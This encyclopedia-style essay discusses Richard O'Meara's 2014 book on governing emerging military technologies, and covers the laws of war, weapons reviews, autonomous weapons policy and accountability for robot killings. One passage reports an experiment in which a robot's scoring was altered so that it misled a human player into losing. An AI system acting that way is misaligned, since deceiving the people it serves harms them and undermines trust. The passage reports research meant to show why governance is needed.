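# Richard O'Meara's Governing Military Technologies in the 21st Century

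## The book, its author and its reception

Richard O'Meara's *Governing Military Technologies in the 21st Century* (2014), subtitled *Ethics and Operations*, is a short monograph on how law and ethics can guide the development and use of new weapons. O'Meara is a retired US Army brigadier general, a lawyer and a university teacher of global affairs. He covers five groups of emerging military technology: robotics, cyberwar (attacks on and through computer networks), human enhancement (drugs, implants and other biotechnology that push soldiers past their natural limits), nanotechnology (the engineering of matter at the scale of billionths of a metre) and non-lethal weapons (used by soldiers and police to stop or disperse people without killing them). O'Meara treats these dissimilar technologies together because the people who must decide about them are in the same position: invention moves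 fast, almost anyone can take part in it, and those who buy and use the results seldom understand how they work.

Palgrave Macmillan released the e-book on 23 October 2014 and the hardcover four days later. The 123-page book is part of Palgrave Pivot, a line for works longer than a journal article and shorter than the usual academic book. The publisher and library records list O'Meara as the sole author, but some booksellers wrongly list others. The Romanian shop Books Express credits the hardcover to O'Meara and Loparo, and the e-book subscription service Perlego adds both Kenneth A. Loparo and Linden Peach.

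### The seven chapters

The first chapter, "Introduction: The Nature of the Problem", opens with the premise that governance may no longer keep up with invention. O'Meara then spends several pages on the older question of how to describe what a new technology does to war. He begins with historians who look at the tools themselves. John Keegan, the British military historian, identified a revolution some 10,000 years ago in the arrival of the bow, the sling, the dagger and the mace, and divided the later history of warfare into stone, flesh, iron and fire. ("Flesh" stands for the horse and its uses in war.) Iron kept a sharper edge than bronze and was cheaper and easier to get, so more men could afford weapons and armies grew. Iron also reshaped societies, because iron tools broke the heavy soils of the steppe and opened them to farming.

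Other writers in the chapter put less emphasis on the tool itself. Max Boot, an American military historian, ties the fate of great powers to their success in harnessing "revolutions in military affairs", by which he means organising around new technology as much as the technology. Williamson Murray argues that technology had little influence on the fighting between 1792 and 1815, but that the Industrial Revolution helped defeat Napoleon by making Britain rich enough to subsidise the coalitions against him. O'Meara also cites the defence analyst Peter Wilson, who counts four revolutions behind the American way of war: one built on fighting vehicles and their communications, one on irregular warfare, one on the nuclear standoff, and a current one on rapid, decisive operations with few casualties.

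This survey matters for governance because each school of history suggests a different thing to regulate. A treaty can ban a particular device, but it is much harder to imagine one that bans a way of organising an army, let alone the growth of an economy.

Chapter 2, "Gadgets and Gizmos", covers the devices. The title is a small joke at O'Meara's own expense, since he complains in the introduction that talk about emerging technologies tends to descend into "ramblings about gadgets and gizmos". Chapter 3, "Innovators and Consumers", covers the culture of the people who make military technology and those who use it. He counts as consumers the general who orders a system, the politician who pays for it, the person whose life it changes and even the Luddite who objects to it. Chapter 4 is "Intended and Unanticipated Consequences".

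O'Meara gives the first four of his seven chapters to the technologies and the people around them, and the next two to governing them. Chapter 5, which Books Express lists as "Contemporary Governance Architecture" and Perlego as "Contemporary Governance and Architecture", covers the arrangements in force when he wrote. Chapter 6, "Arms around the Problem: Suggestions for Future Governance", contains his proposals. Chapter 7 is a brief conclusion.

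### Legal and policy terms

"Governance" in the book's title is broader than law. It covers all the means by which people steer the development and use of a technology, including treaties between states, a defence ministry's own policies, the conditions attached to research money, and the codes of conduct of engineers and officers. Critics who speak of a "governance gap" mean that, in their view, law and ethics respond more slowly than technology changes.

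The law of armed conflict, which many lawyers call international humanitarian law, is the body of international rules on how the parties to a war may fight it. It comes partly from treaties, above all the four Geneva Conventions of 1949 and their later protocols, and partly from custom that binds every state. It applies to both sides, whichever started the war.

Two rules of the law of war recur in almost every argument about new weapons. Distinction requires a force to aim its attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality applies once a target is lawful. Suppose an enemy rocket launcher stands beside an occupied block of flats. The launcher is a military objective, but the commander must not fire on it if the civilian deaths, injuries and damage he expects would be excessive compared with the military advantage he anticipates. The rule gives no ratio. The commander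 has to judge in advance, using the information available, which is why people disagree so sharply about whether a machine could make that judgement.

A weapons review is a state's legal check of a new weapon before its forces use it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires each state that has joined the protocol to determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. The state does the review itself, and the article does not require it to publish the result. The United States never ratified the protocol, but the Department of Defense reviews American weapons under its own policy.

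Soft law means norms that guide conduct without binding legal force, such as codes of conduct and political declarations. A government that breaks a soft-law promise breaches no treaty, though it may damage its reputation. But states can usually agree on soft law faster than on a treaty, and companies and professional bodies, which cannot join most treaties, can also commit to it.

### The author and the origins of the book

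O'Meara had fought under these rules before he advised on them. According to his curriculum vitae, he enlisted in the army in 1967, became an infantry officer in 1968 and served in Vietnam in 1969 and 1970. He moved to the Judge Advocate General's Corps, the army's legal branch, in 1972 and earned his law degree from Fordham University in 1975. He advised American forces in Panama on international law during the invasion that began in December 1989, and then advised the Panamanian government that resulted. From 1996 to 2000, as a brigadier general, he was the main adviser to the army's top lawyer on a reserve force of 3,000 attorneys and paralegals. He also taught the law of war to soldiers and officials abroad, in countries including Rwanda, Cambodia and Iraq.

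O'Meara turned to technology late in his career. He was a resident fellow at the US Naval Academy's Stockdale Center for Ethical Leadership in 2009–2010. The centre's McCain Conference that year was on emerging military technologies, and he spoke there on "Contemporary Governance Architecture Regarding Emerging Military Robotics Technology". He gave two related talks in 2010, one to the International Studies Association on seven ethical dilemmas that such technologies raise, and one in Denver to the unmanned systems industry's trade association on ethics for those systems. In 2011 he completed a doctorate in global affairs at Rutgers University, where he had taught since 2005.

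Two publications followed in 2011. O'Meara wrote a chapter, "Contemporary Governance Architecture Regarding Robotics Technology: An Assessment", for *Robot Ethics*, which Patrick Lin, Keith Abney and George Bekey edited for MIT Press. He also co-wrote an article in the *Columbia Science and Technology Law Review*, "International Governance of Autonomous Military Robots", with Gary Marchant, Braden Allenby, Ronald Arkin, Edward Barrett, Jason Borenstein, Lyn Gaudet, Orde Kittrie, Patrick Lin, George Lucas and Jared Silberman. The group included lawyers, ethicists and at least one working roboticist. O'Meara is the sole author of the chapter and the book, but the article's proposals belong to all eleven co-authors.

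The phrase "contemporary governance architecture" appears in the 2010 talk, the MIT Press chapter and the book's fifth chapter, which very probably grew out of the other two. O'Meara had worked on armed robots for about four years before he published the book. He had also at least been a consultant on human enhancement, in 2011, to a project on the risks, ethics and policy of "enhanced warfighters" funded by the Greenwall Foundation, which supports bioethics research. The talks and publications he lists from before 2014 do not mention cyberwar, nanotechnology or non-lethal weapons in their titles. He may well have covered these under the general heading of emerging technologies, as in a 2012 lecture on the laws of war at the Chautauqua Institution, a lecture and arts centre in New York state. Still, readers have more reason to trust him as a specialist on robots than on the book's other four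 subjects.

### Reception

The publisher's page carries four endorsements of O'Meara's book. Allenby, of Arizona State University, calls it "timely, considered, and important". Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, writes that O'Meara brings together debates on the ethics of new weapons that had been going on separately around the world. Lucas, then at the Naval Postgraduate School, praises the book's mix of operational knowledge with legal and moral analysis. Arkin, who directed the mobile robot laboratory at the Georgia Institute of Technology, says it is the first book he has seen that tackles "the big five technological threats all in one place".

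All four men were O'Meara's co-authors on the 2011 article, and Lin had also edited the volume containing O'Meara's robotics chapter. Publishers usually get endorsements from people who know the author, so there is nothing improper in this, but praise from collaborators is poor evidence of what a sceptical reader would have thought of the book. Arkin's endorsement has lasted longest. The sales description on Perlego repeats most of it nearly word for word, but changes his "first book I've seen" to "one of the first books".

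José de Arimateia da Cruz (2015), a political scientist from outside that circle, reviewed the book on pages 121 and 122 of the autumn issue of *Parameters*, the US Army War College's quarterly. The journal's readers are largely the senior officers and defence officials whom O'Meara describes as consumers of technology. The college's *Civ-Mil relationships, Gray-zone wars, coercive gradualism* (2015) announced the issue on 11 December, more than thirteen months after the book was published.

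Researchers in other fields have also drawn on his work, though the clearest example involves the MIT Press chapter rather than the monograph. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Dieter Vanderelst and Alan Winfield (2016) tested whether a robot built to behave well could easily be made to behave badly. They used two humanoid robots, each 60 centimetres tall, in a version of the shell game, a street swindle in which a player guesses which cup hides a ball. One robot stood in for a human player, who had to choose between two buttons without knowing which was correct, while the other acted as an assistant that knew the answer. About once a second, the assistant's software predicted the results of five possible actions: doing nothing, walking to either button, or pointing at either button. It then scored each result and, if the scores differed enough, carried out the best action.

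The three versions of the assistant differed by a single line of code, which set the score it gave to predicted outcomes. Write *q*ₕ for how good an outcome is for the human and *q*ᵣ for how good it is for the robot. With the score set to *q*ₕ, the assistant waved its arms to warn the player away from the wrong button. With the score set to *q*ᵣ, it ignored the player and went for the reward itself. With the score set to −*q*ₕ, it misled the player into losing, though it gained nothing by doing so.

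Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that engineers cannot prevent the misuse of robots by building ethical ones, and that prevention requires governance backed by legislation. Here they cite O'Meara for the claim that national and international law already applies directly to robots used as weapons, and add that robots are likely to outgrow that law. The citation takes up half a sentence in a paper about something else, and the reference list mistakenly repeats O'Meara's chapter under the name of Peter Asaro, who wrote a different chapter in the same volume. Still, it shows roboticists relying on O'Meara for an account of existing law, the subject he was best placed to explain.

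O'Meara kept lecturing on the subject, at Rutgers in 2015 and at the Australian Defence College in 2018. The fullest later treatment from his circle of collaborators is *Law, Ethics and Emerging Military Technologies* by Lucas (2023), one of his endorsers. Like O'Meara, Lucas identifies problems of governance and proposes remedies, for weapons newly in service or close to it. He argues that proposals to change the rules closely track critics' anxieties about the technologies, including the fear that they will spread and do unforeseen damage. He starts from the proverb that law and morality always lag behind technological innovation, which is close to O'Meara's starting point nine years earlier.

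## New military technologies and the claim that governance lags behind them

O'Meara argues in his first chapter that governance lags behind new military technologies, and the titles of the next three chapters move from devices to people to consequences. His argument has to apply to five groups of technology that have little in common technically. Work his collaborators published in 2010 and 2011 gives a good idea of what those technologies were.

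### The five groups of technology

Robotics had the most weapons already in service. *International Governance of Autonomous Military Robots*, a 2011 article by Marchant, Allenby, O'Meara and others, describes several systems in which a person is responsible for the use of lethal force but does not directly supervise it. One is Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that defends a warship against incoming missiles. In automatic mode, it finds, tracks and fires at a target, then checks whether the target has been destroyed. The crew decides when to switch this mode on but does not approve each burst. People have even less control over CAPTOR, a sea mine with a torpedo inside. They choose where to lay it, and it then waits underwater until it detects a passing submarine and releases the torpedo with no further human decision.

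TALON SWORDS looks far more like the popular idea of a robot soldier. It is a small tracked vehicle that carries a machine gun or a .50-calibre rifle, and three of them spent more than a year in Iraq. A soldier operates it by remote control and alone decides whether to shoot. Lin (2010), in *Military 2.0*, says that it seems to have no autonomy, as its manufacturer admits, and does not count it as a robot. Of these systems, it is the most likely to alarm a newspaper reader, although it left humans the most control and two naval systems from the Cold War left them the least. The governance question is who answers for an unlawful killing that no person specifically chose. The philosopher Robert Sparrow considered the programmer, the commanding officer and the machine, and found serious difficulties with holding each responsible.

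The best-known case in cyberwar at the time was Stuxnet, malicious software that came to light in 2010 after damaging centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It raised the question of whether sabotage through a network counts as an act of war. *The Ethics of Acquiring Disruptive Military Technologies*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, argues that an act of war is violent, instrumental and political, and that no cyberattack had yet been all three. Many operations therefore fall outside the norms of both peace and war.

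Lin lists human enhancement projects that the US military was funding around 2010. One of them, Peak Soldier Performance, also known as Metabolic Dominance, aimed to keep soldiers performing at a high level with a dietary supplement and a suit that lowered the body's core temperature. Since most soldiers return to civilian life, he asks whether such changes must be temporary or reversible. Anyone writing a rule on enhancement would also need to define it. Lin's list includes a powered exoskeleton, but the *Texas National Security Review* article excludes exoskeletons because a soldier puts one on.

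Nanotechnology is more a component of other technologies than a weapon in itself. Lin expected nanoelectronics to make computers small enough for soldiers to wear or carry inside their bodies, and he cited a civilian invention from 2009, an electronic contact lens that could serve as a display. It is hard to say what a treaty on military nanotechnology would prohibit if the same component goes into lenses for both surgeons and snipers. Louis Del Monte later wrote about the weapons in *Nanoweapons* (2017), which a reviewer in *Strategic Studies Quarterly* counts among the calls to consider the international implications of such weapons.

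MAARS, the successor to SWORDS, could carry non-lethal weapons alongside a grenade launcher or a machine gun. An operator with that choice can stop someone without killing him, but may also use force on people he would otherwise have left alone. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 allows police to use tear gas, one such weapon, against rioters but forbids armies to use it as a method of warfare. A military patrol facing an angry crowd does not fit clearly into either category.

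### The genie and the shaman

O'Meara opens the book with a fable about a genie that is out of its bottle and offers someone three wishes. The person could win the world with a good guess or bring catastrophe with a bad one, and the genie is in a hurry. The person runs for advice to the shamans, who created the genie or at least discovered how to release it, but they are busy with new genies and new bottles. One of them might stop to help, but more probably he will say "You're on your own kid" and go back into his tent.

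O'Meara compares the consumer of technology to a person with wishes and the innovator to a shaman. He says technological devices are "magic" to consumers because they cannot understand how anyone made them, how they work inside, or everything they might do. The innovator knows the device but has given little thought to what his customer should do with it.

O'Meara adds two claims outside the fable. The first is that innovation is now "democratized", meaning it is "available to anyone with minimal constraints" and grows in unregulated spaces. The second is that demand for new technology is accelerating, because an army that fails to keep up may meet disaster on the battlefield. Together, the four claims imply that rules arrive late. The people with the authority to make rules don't understand the technology well enough, and the experts are busy with other things. Too many people can build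 these technologies for anyone to supervise them all, and no army feels able to wait. O'Meara fears that technology's unintended potential could overtake humankind and perhaps destroy it. He is more careful about whether the situation is new, writing only that contemporary innovation "may well" depart from older patterns.

### Iron as an unanticipated consequence

In this argument, the danger comes from effects that nobody planned for. O'Meara takes an example from Keegan, the adoption of iron some three thousand years ago. A chieftain who took up iron presumably wanted better or cheaper blades, but iron also led to larger armies and new farmland on the steppe. It also changed relations between the river civilisations, which had dominated war with bronze and the horse, and the peoples outside them.

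An unanticipated consequence is one that people did not foresee, while an unintended consequence is one they did not want but may have foreseen. Lin gives an example of an unintended but foreseeable effect: if robots replace soldiers, war does a government less political damage, and governments may start more wars. The difference matters in law because proportionality requires a commander to weigh the civilian harm he expects, which gives him no guidance on harm that nobody has thought of. The encyclopedia article *Unintended Consequences* names the sociologist Robert Merton as one of the first to analyse the problem systematically, in 1936. Merton pointed to the need to act despite uncertainty, the shortage of time and energy, and the way personal interests shape what people see. At least the first two are present in O'Meara's fable.

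Iron is a good illustration of the idea but weaker evidence of the danger. Nobody knows what the early ironworkers expected, so the claim that they were surprised is a guess made in hindsight. The changes also took centuries, and the people who ate the grain welcomed many of them. Black (2013) argues in *War and Technology* that technology is not an independent variable, and this applies to iron because cheap swords do not produce a larger army until somebody recruits, feeds and commands it.

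A 1991 episode that Marchant and colleagues recount fits the definition more exactly. During the Gulf War, an unarmed Pioneer drone flew towards Faylaka Island to assess the damage from the battleship *Wisconsin*'s guns. Several Iraqi soldiers saw it coming and raised makeshift white flags to avoid another shelling. This raised the question of how an aircraft with no crew could accept a surrender.

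### Do buyers and makers fit the fable?

Not knowing how a device works matters less than the fable suggests. A ship's captain can govern the use of Phalanx without understanding its software. He needs to know what it will shoot at, how often it makes mistakes and how to turn it off, and he can learn most of that from tests. Not knowing how a device works is more dangerous when tests in one setting reveal little about how it will perform in another, as with a machine that has to distinguish combatants from civilians in an unfamiliar town.

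The experts' disagreements are a bigger problem for anyone who has to write a rule. Marchant and colleagues say that Phalanx, self-guiding missiles and even landmines are robotic by some definitions, and they include SWORDS in their discussion of robotic systems. Lin, one of those colleagues, does not count SWORDS or conventional landmines as robots in his own paper. A politician who wanted to ban armed robots could therefore get conflicting advice from the same group of experts about which weapons to include.

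Technologists who are indifferent to the consequences of their inventions are harder to find among weapons builders. Lin puts the US government's research and development budget for 2010 at about $143 billion, with some 60 per cent going to national defence. A government that spends this much can specify what it wants and insist on tests and warnings. Some engineers were also working on governance themselves. Arkin, the roboticist among O'Meara's co-authors, had published *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* in 2009.

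The fable better describes technology that begins in civilian life. O'Meara quotes Williamson Murray's view that military technology drove civilian technology from 1914 to 1989, and that civilian computing and communications have since taken the lead. FitzGerald and Parziale (2017), in *As technology goes democratic, nations lose military control*, say that developers now pay more attention to hundreds of millions of ordinary users than to the far fewer in governments and armed forces, which leaves governments little influence. A defence ministry can question the company that builds its ship's gun, but it has much less influence over the designer of a phone chip that ends up in someone else's drone.

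### How widely available is the technology?

Others shared O'Meara's view that almost anyone could now take part. The National Academies' *Emerging and Readily Available Technologies and National Security* describes fields with low barriers to entry, including information technology, synthetic biology and nanotechnology, in which knowledge is easy to get and advances can take months instead of years. NATO (2020) warned that states and non-state actors can do damage in new ways by cleverly combining readily available technologies.

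The cases in *The Ethics of Acquiring Disruptive Military Technologies* partly support the claim. Islamic State gave its fighters Captagon, an amphetamine that keeps users awake and dulls pain, which was a crude form of enhancement that needed no research programme. In September 2019 the Houthi movement in Yemen claimed responsibility for a drone and cruise missile attack on Saudi oil facilities that pushed up world oil prices by 20 per cent. However, there is evidence that Iranian proxies in Iraq launched the attack, so it may not show that a small group can use such weapons without a state's backing.

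Two events in cryptography in 2026 provide a sharper test of the claim. RSA, a widely used encryption method, relies on a large public number that is the product of two secret primes, and it is safe only as long as recovering the primes from that number remains extremely slow. RSA-896 is a challenge number of this kind, 896 bits (270 decimal digits) long. Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, gives its two factors, which he found on 19 September with Anthropic's AI model Claude. Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, reports that Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to graphics processors (GPUs), and that the job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, adds that the software was open-source and that the job ran on idle GPUs. Eric Lu of the company Cognition had used another AI agent to set the previous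 record, on an 862-bit number.

The need for specialist skill clearly fell. A team of academic specialists had set the 829-bit record that stood from 2020, whereas Weis used an AI agent and other people's code. The need for hardware fell much less. Using thirty GPU-years in ten days requires about 1,100 processors running continuously. If each cost two dollars an hour to rent, the total would be roughly half a million dollars, which a government could easily afford but most individuals could not.

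Longer keys are also much harder to break. With the number field sieve, the best published factoring method, the work needed to factor a number *N* grows roughly as exp[1.92 (ln *N*)^(1/3) (ln ln *N*)^(2/3)]. By that formula, factoring a 1024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work as factoring RSA-896, and a 2048-bit number takes tens of billions of times as much. These estimates fit Weis's view, reported by Ivezic, that 1024-bit keys are now vulnerable to many organisations with large GPU fleets, and Ivezic's own judgement that conventional computers still cannot break RSA-2048.

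In the second case, the crucial tools were not widely available. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies say there is no immediate threat to the public. They promptly reported the findings to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They have also restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

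Anthropic and OpenAI did report what they found. But they present the testing as best practice and mention no law that obliged them to report the results, so O'Meara's phrase about unregulated spaces fits the case better than his phrase about anyone. Their monopoly may be short, because two companies reached such results independently and, as they note in their statement, American laboratories are not the only ones. The most powerful capabilities seem to belong to a few developers at first and spread later, which gives governments some time to act, though nobody can say how much.

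### Rivalry, and whether lag is a defect

Rivalry puts pressure on states to develop new military technologies. *The Ethics of Acquiring Disruptive Military Technologies* describes a dilemma in which a state that develops a risky technology may cause unjust harm, while one that refuses may leave its citizens exposed to a less scrupulous enemy. Cheap weapons make this worse because they let weaker opponents challenge strong states, and everyone then develops faster. But pressure does not always produce speed. Marchant and colleagues note that in 2001 Congress called for a third of the military's deep-strike aircraft to be unmanned by 2010 and a third of its ground vehicles by 2015. The ground vehicles came nowhere near the target, so in that case engineering lagged behind the law.

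The history of the submarine suggests that governance can also fail when the law is in place in time. Britain foresaw the threat to its battleships well enough to lose no dreadnought to a German submarine in the First World War, though its merchant fleet suffered terribly. It then tried to have submarine warfare banned, and failed. A 1936 agreement instead required warships, including submarines, to ensure the safety of a merchant ship's crew and passengers before sinking it. Germany and the United States both waged unrestricted submarine warfare in the next war anyway. Faster lawmaking would not have prevented this, because the rule already existed and states at war wanted the advantage more than they wanted to keep their word. Lin mentions a much older failure, Pope Innocent II's ban on the crossbow in 1139, which armies ignored.

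Some lag is inherent in general rules. A rule against attacking civilians does not need a new clause for every weapon, and lawyers often need a real device to examine before they can settle how the rule applies. This may or may not be enough for armed robots. A rule written too early might also lock in the wrong definition, as the disagreement over what counts as a robot suggests. Delay does harm when the damage is irreversible or when a practice becomes established before anyone has judged it. Marchant and colleagues drew that lesson from the controversy over remotely piloted drones, and wanted lethal autonomous robots to be debated before they were deployed.

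Sometimes the rules come first and users are slow to adopt them. In 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology issued its first post-quantum encryption standards, to guard against quantum computers powerful enough to break existing encryption, though nobody had yet built one. The weaknesses of 2026 do not affect those standards, which rest on different mathematics. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish switching to the standards several years from now, but have brought the date forward to the first half of 2027.

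Lucas calls the lag of law and morality proverbial. A lag that old cannot set this century apart, so O'Meara needs the stronger claim that the gap is growing. His opening chapter asserts that demand is accelerating but does not measure it, and lawyers had already had some thirty years to think about weapons that fire without a human decision, such as Phalanx and CAPTOR. Lucas also relies on duties that do not depend on new statutes, since engineers, officers and medical staff already have professional obligations to avoid reckless endangerment and criminal negligence. Those obligations would apply to the shaman in his tent if he belongs to a profession, but they would do little about a stranger with an AI agent and rented processors.

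## How existing law and policy applied to armed robots

O'Meara's fifth chapter moves from the technologies to the rules already in force. He had worked most on armed robots, and the 2011 article he wrote with Marchant and nine other colleagues explains how those rules applied to them. The group found no law or treaty specifically on military robots, only a "patchwork" of older rules, and concluded that the "contemporary governance architecture" for such robots appeared "wholly inadequate to the task".

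In *Losing Humanity* (2012), Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic argued that fully autonomous weapons could not comply with the law of armed conflict. Schmitt, who headed the international law department at the US Naval War College, replied in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2013) that existing law was adequate to govern them.

### Why armies wanted autonomy

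Marchant and colleagues write about lethal autonomous robots, which can use lethal force without human control or intervention. Most people now call them autonomous weapon systems. Robots of any kind allow fewer soldiers to cover more ground and keep them away from the most dangerous jobs. Autonomous robots can also keep working after losing a radio link, which would leave a remote-controlled robot of little use, and they can react much faster than robots that need a person to approve every shot. Robots also had political appeal because Americans expected their forces to be able to fight anywhere but had become less willing to accept casualties, and an ageing population would supply fewer recruits.

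Operators can change how autonomous some weapons are. Aegis, a computerised fire-control system on US Navy ships, has four modes. In "semiautomatic", people decide whether to fire. In "automatic special", they set the priorities and Aegis works out how to carry them out. In "automatic", it works without their input, although they remain in the loop, and in "casualty" it does whatever it calculates is necessary to save the ship. Whether Aegis fits the definition of a lethal autonomous robot therefore depends on its mode. Marchant and colleagues warn that a rule aimed at the technology may be ineffective, because how people intend to use it matters more.

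### What each rule controls and where it stops

The law of armed conflict applies to all weapons, including robots. Marchant and colleagues list five of its principles that the United States generally honours. Two are distinction, which they call discrimination, and proportionality. Military necessity limits force to what an army needs to make the enemy submit promptly, and command responsibility makes superiors liable if they fail to act against crimes they could foresee. The remaining principle bans weapons that by their nature cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering. Schmitt points out that autonomy hardly affects this principle, because it concerns what a weapon does to the person it hits, not how the weapon selected him.

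These principles govern what forces may do in war but give engineers little guidance. In the 1990s the International Committee of the Red Cross tried to make the ban on unnecessary suffering measurable. Among other tests, it proposed outlawing weapons that kill more than 25 per cent of their victims in the field or more than 5 per cent in hospital. The United States and most other governments rejected the criteria, which took no account of military necessity. Marchant and colleagues conclude that the principles are too ambiguous, and their legal status too uncertain, to restrain lethal robots on their own. They overstate the legal uncertainty. Schmitt treats distinction and proportionality as customary law, which binds all states, including the United States.

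Rules of engagement are a military command's own orders on when, where and against whom its forces may use force. They can be stricter than the law but cannot permit what the law forbids. A command might, for example, forbid its troops to fire near a mosque even at a lawful target. Marchant and colleagues mention these rules without analysing them. The rules bind only the force that issues them, and its commanders can change them from one operation to the next. Soldiers must interpret terms such as "hostile intent", which a programmer would have to turn into something a sensor can measure.

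American defence policy changed between the article and O'Meara's book, when the Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012. The directive, which Schmitt quotes at length, requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It allows semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a person has selected. Human-supervised weapons may choose targets themselves when they defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, but they may not target people. Fully autonomous weapons may use only non-lethal means, such as jamming, against equipment.

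The directive did not ban anything outright, but it required three senior officials to approve any weapon outside those categories before development and again before it entered service. It was also only department policy, which the department could rewrite, and it did not bind other countries.

The earliest legal check on a new weapon is the review under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, which takes place while a state can still alter or abandon the design. Marchant and colleagues date the protocol to 1997 instead of 1977 and wrongly say that the United States never signed it. Schmitt argues that customary law requires every state to review a new weapon before using it. American policy requires two reviews of an autonomous weapon. US Air Force lawyers ask whether a specific rule prohibits the weapon, whether its design is calculated to cause superfluous injury, and whether its users can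 direct it at a specific military objective.

Those questions generally do not cover proportionality, because reviewers consider a weapon's normal or expected use, while proportionality depends on the circumstances of each attack. Schmitt himself doubts that reviews will restrict autonomous weapons as a class.

Human Rights Watch also worried about gaps in practice. American military lawyers reportedly decided that the newly armed Predator drone needed no review because the drone and its missile had each passed one separately. Schmitt does not defend that decision, but he cites later policy that requires reviews of complete weapon systems and of significant modifications. A robot that continues to learn after its review is a harder problem. As Marchant and colleagues observe, if designers could predict what a robot would learn, they could program it to behave that way from the start. Cochrane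 (2020), in *Conducting Article 36 Legal Reviews for Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a memo from the US Military Academy at West Point, called such weapons a near-term reality and proposed two new sections to deal with them.

Marchant and colleagues judged the existing mix of rules "wholly inadequate" against four criteria for good governance: clear expectations, realistic solutions, a role for everyone affected and measurable results. They do not assess each rule against each criterion, so their verdict is broader than the evidence they give for it.

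### An armed man at a tea stall

Suppose an army sends a tracked robot with a machine gun to guard a road through a town. Its camera shows a man with a rifle beside a tea stall where six people are waiting. He may be an insurgent, an off-duty policeman or the stallholder's guard.

Under the principle of distinction, the robot may attack the man only if he belongs to the enemy's forces or is a civilian taking a direct part in the fighting. His rifle alone does not prove either. In case of doubt, the law presumes that he is a civilian, but Schmitt explains that the doubt must be enough to make a reasonable attacker hesitate. Schmitt suggests that software could estimate from sensor readings how likely someone is to be a lawful target. Signs that the person is a child would lower the estimate, and signs that he is firing a weapon would raise it. Human operators would decide how much doubt the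 robot could accept, and could allow more in the middle of a battle than on a quiet street.

The reliability of a robot's identifications depends on the setting, as some invented numbers show. Suppose the software flags 90 per cent of the enemy fighters it sees and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the other armed men. If *p* is the proportion of armed men in the area who are enemy fighters, the probability that a flagged man is a fighter is 0.9*p* / [0.9*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*)]. This is more than 99 per cent on a front line where *p* is 0.95, but only 32 per cent in a town where *p* is 0.05, so about two out of three flagged men in the town are not fighters. The law sets no minimum probability, but any reasonable attacker ought to hesitate at 32 per cent.

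Suppose the man starts shooting at an army patrol. He is now a lawful target, and proportionality requires the robot to estimate the likely harm to the six people at the stall. American forces already make such estimates using a procedure that considers a weapon's precision, its blast and the probable number of civilians nearby. The result determines how senior the approving officer must be, not whether the attack is lawful. Schmitt expects that a machine could usually produce estimates at least as reliable.

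Military advantage would be much harder for the robot to assess. Stopping the gunman is worth more if he has pinned down a platoon than if the patrol has already driven out of range. Schmitt proposes that people set a cautious maximum for civilian harm in advance, which the software could adjust within limits. In his examples, a robot might accept more harm to destroy a tank that is heading for the front or is part of a large formation. The method suits tanks because their number and direction are good clues to their military value, but a robot would have far fewer such clues about a single gunman in a crowd.

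Even a proportionate attack can be unlawful. An attacker must do everything feasible to verify the target and, among the means that would achieve the same military result, must choose the one likely to harm civilians least. If a soldier with a rifle could stop the gunman with less danger to the people at the stall, and without serious risk to himself, the army is not allowed to use the robot. Schmitt calls this requirement the key to the controversy. It could also favour using the robot, if better sensors or a non-lethal weapon made the robot the safer choice.

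### Arkin's case for the robot

Arkin, the roboticist among O'Meara's co-authors, thought that a machine might eventually do better on that street than a soldier would. Routledge, which sells his 2009 book, quotes his hypothesis that robots "can behave more ethically in the battlefield than humans currently can". Marchant and colleagues give six reasons, all from the book. Among them, a robot need not protect itself, so it can hold its fire in uncertain cases, and in the example it could drive closer and risk being shot. It may one day have better sensors than a person. It feels no fear or anger, and it can combine information from more sources in less time. It could also watch the soldiers beside it and report their crimes, which might discourage them from committing any.

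The other reason is "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already believe. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner that they thought was descending to attack them. Schmitt notes that the ship's computers had correctly shown the airliner climbing.

Arkin proposed building legal restraint into the weapon with software called an "ethical governor". According to Human Rights Watch, the software first checks whether the law of war or the rules of engagement forbid the attack, and whether the robot's orders require it. It weighs the likely civilian harm against the military value of the target only after these checks. *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, Just Security's summary of Arkin's book, likewise states that the robot may attack only if the rules of engagement oblige it to and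 no law of war forbids it. The robot therefore holds fire by default, while most soldiers have more latitude because their rules usually let them shoot even when they aren't required to.

Arkin's reasons are predictions, as the 2011 article acknowledges. Its account of them comes from his book, so the other ten signatures add little independent support. His most convincing points are about human failings that a machine would lack. But a fearless robot that mistakes a guard for an insurgent will still kill the guard. Human Rights Watch argues that emotion also restrains soldiers, who may refuse to fire on people they pity, and that a dictator could rely on robots to attack his own citizens. Schmitt replies that unchecked emotion had the opposite effect in Rwanda and the Balkans. Both are right about people, but neither point shows how well a robot would identify its targets.

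### Who answers for a mistake?

Suppose the man was a guard doing his job, and the robot killed him although he never fired. Sparrow's 2007 article "Killer Robots" starts from the principle that somebody must be answerable for deaths in war. The programmer cannot foresee everything a learning machine will do, and may have warned the army that the robot would sometimes make mistakes. The commander sent the robot to that road but did not choose the target, and the more freedom the robot has, the less his orders explain what it did. The robot selected the target, but nobody can meaningfully punish it. Sparrow concludes that holding any of them responsible would be unfair, and that using such weapons is therefore wrong.

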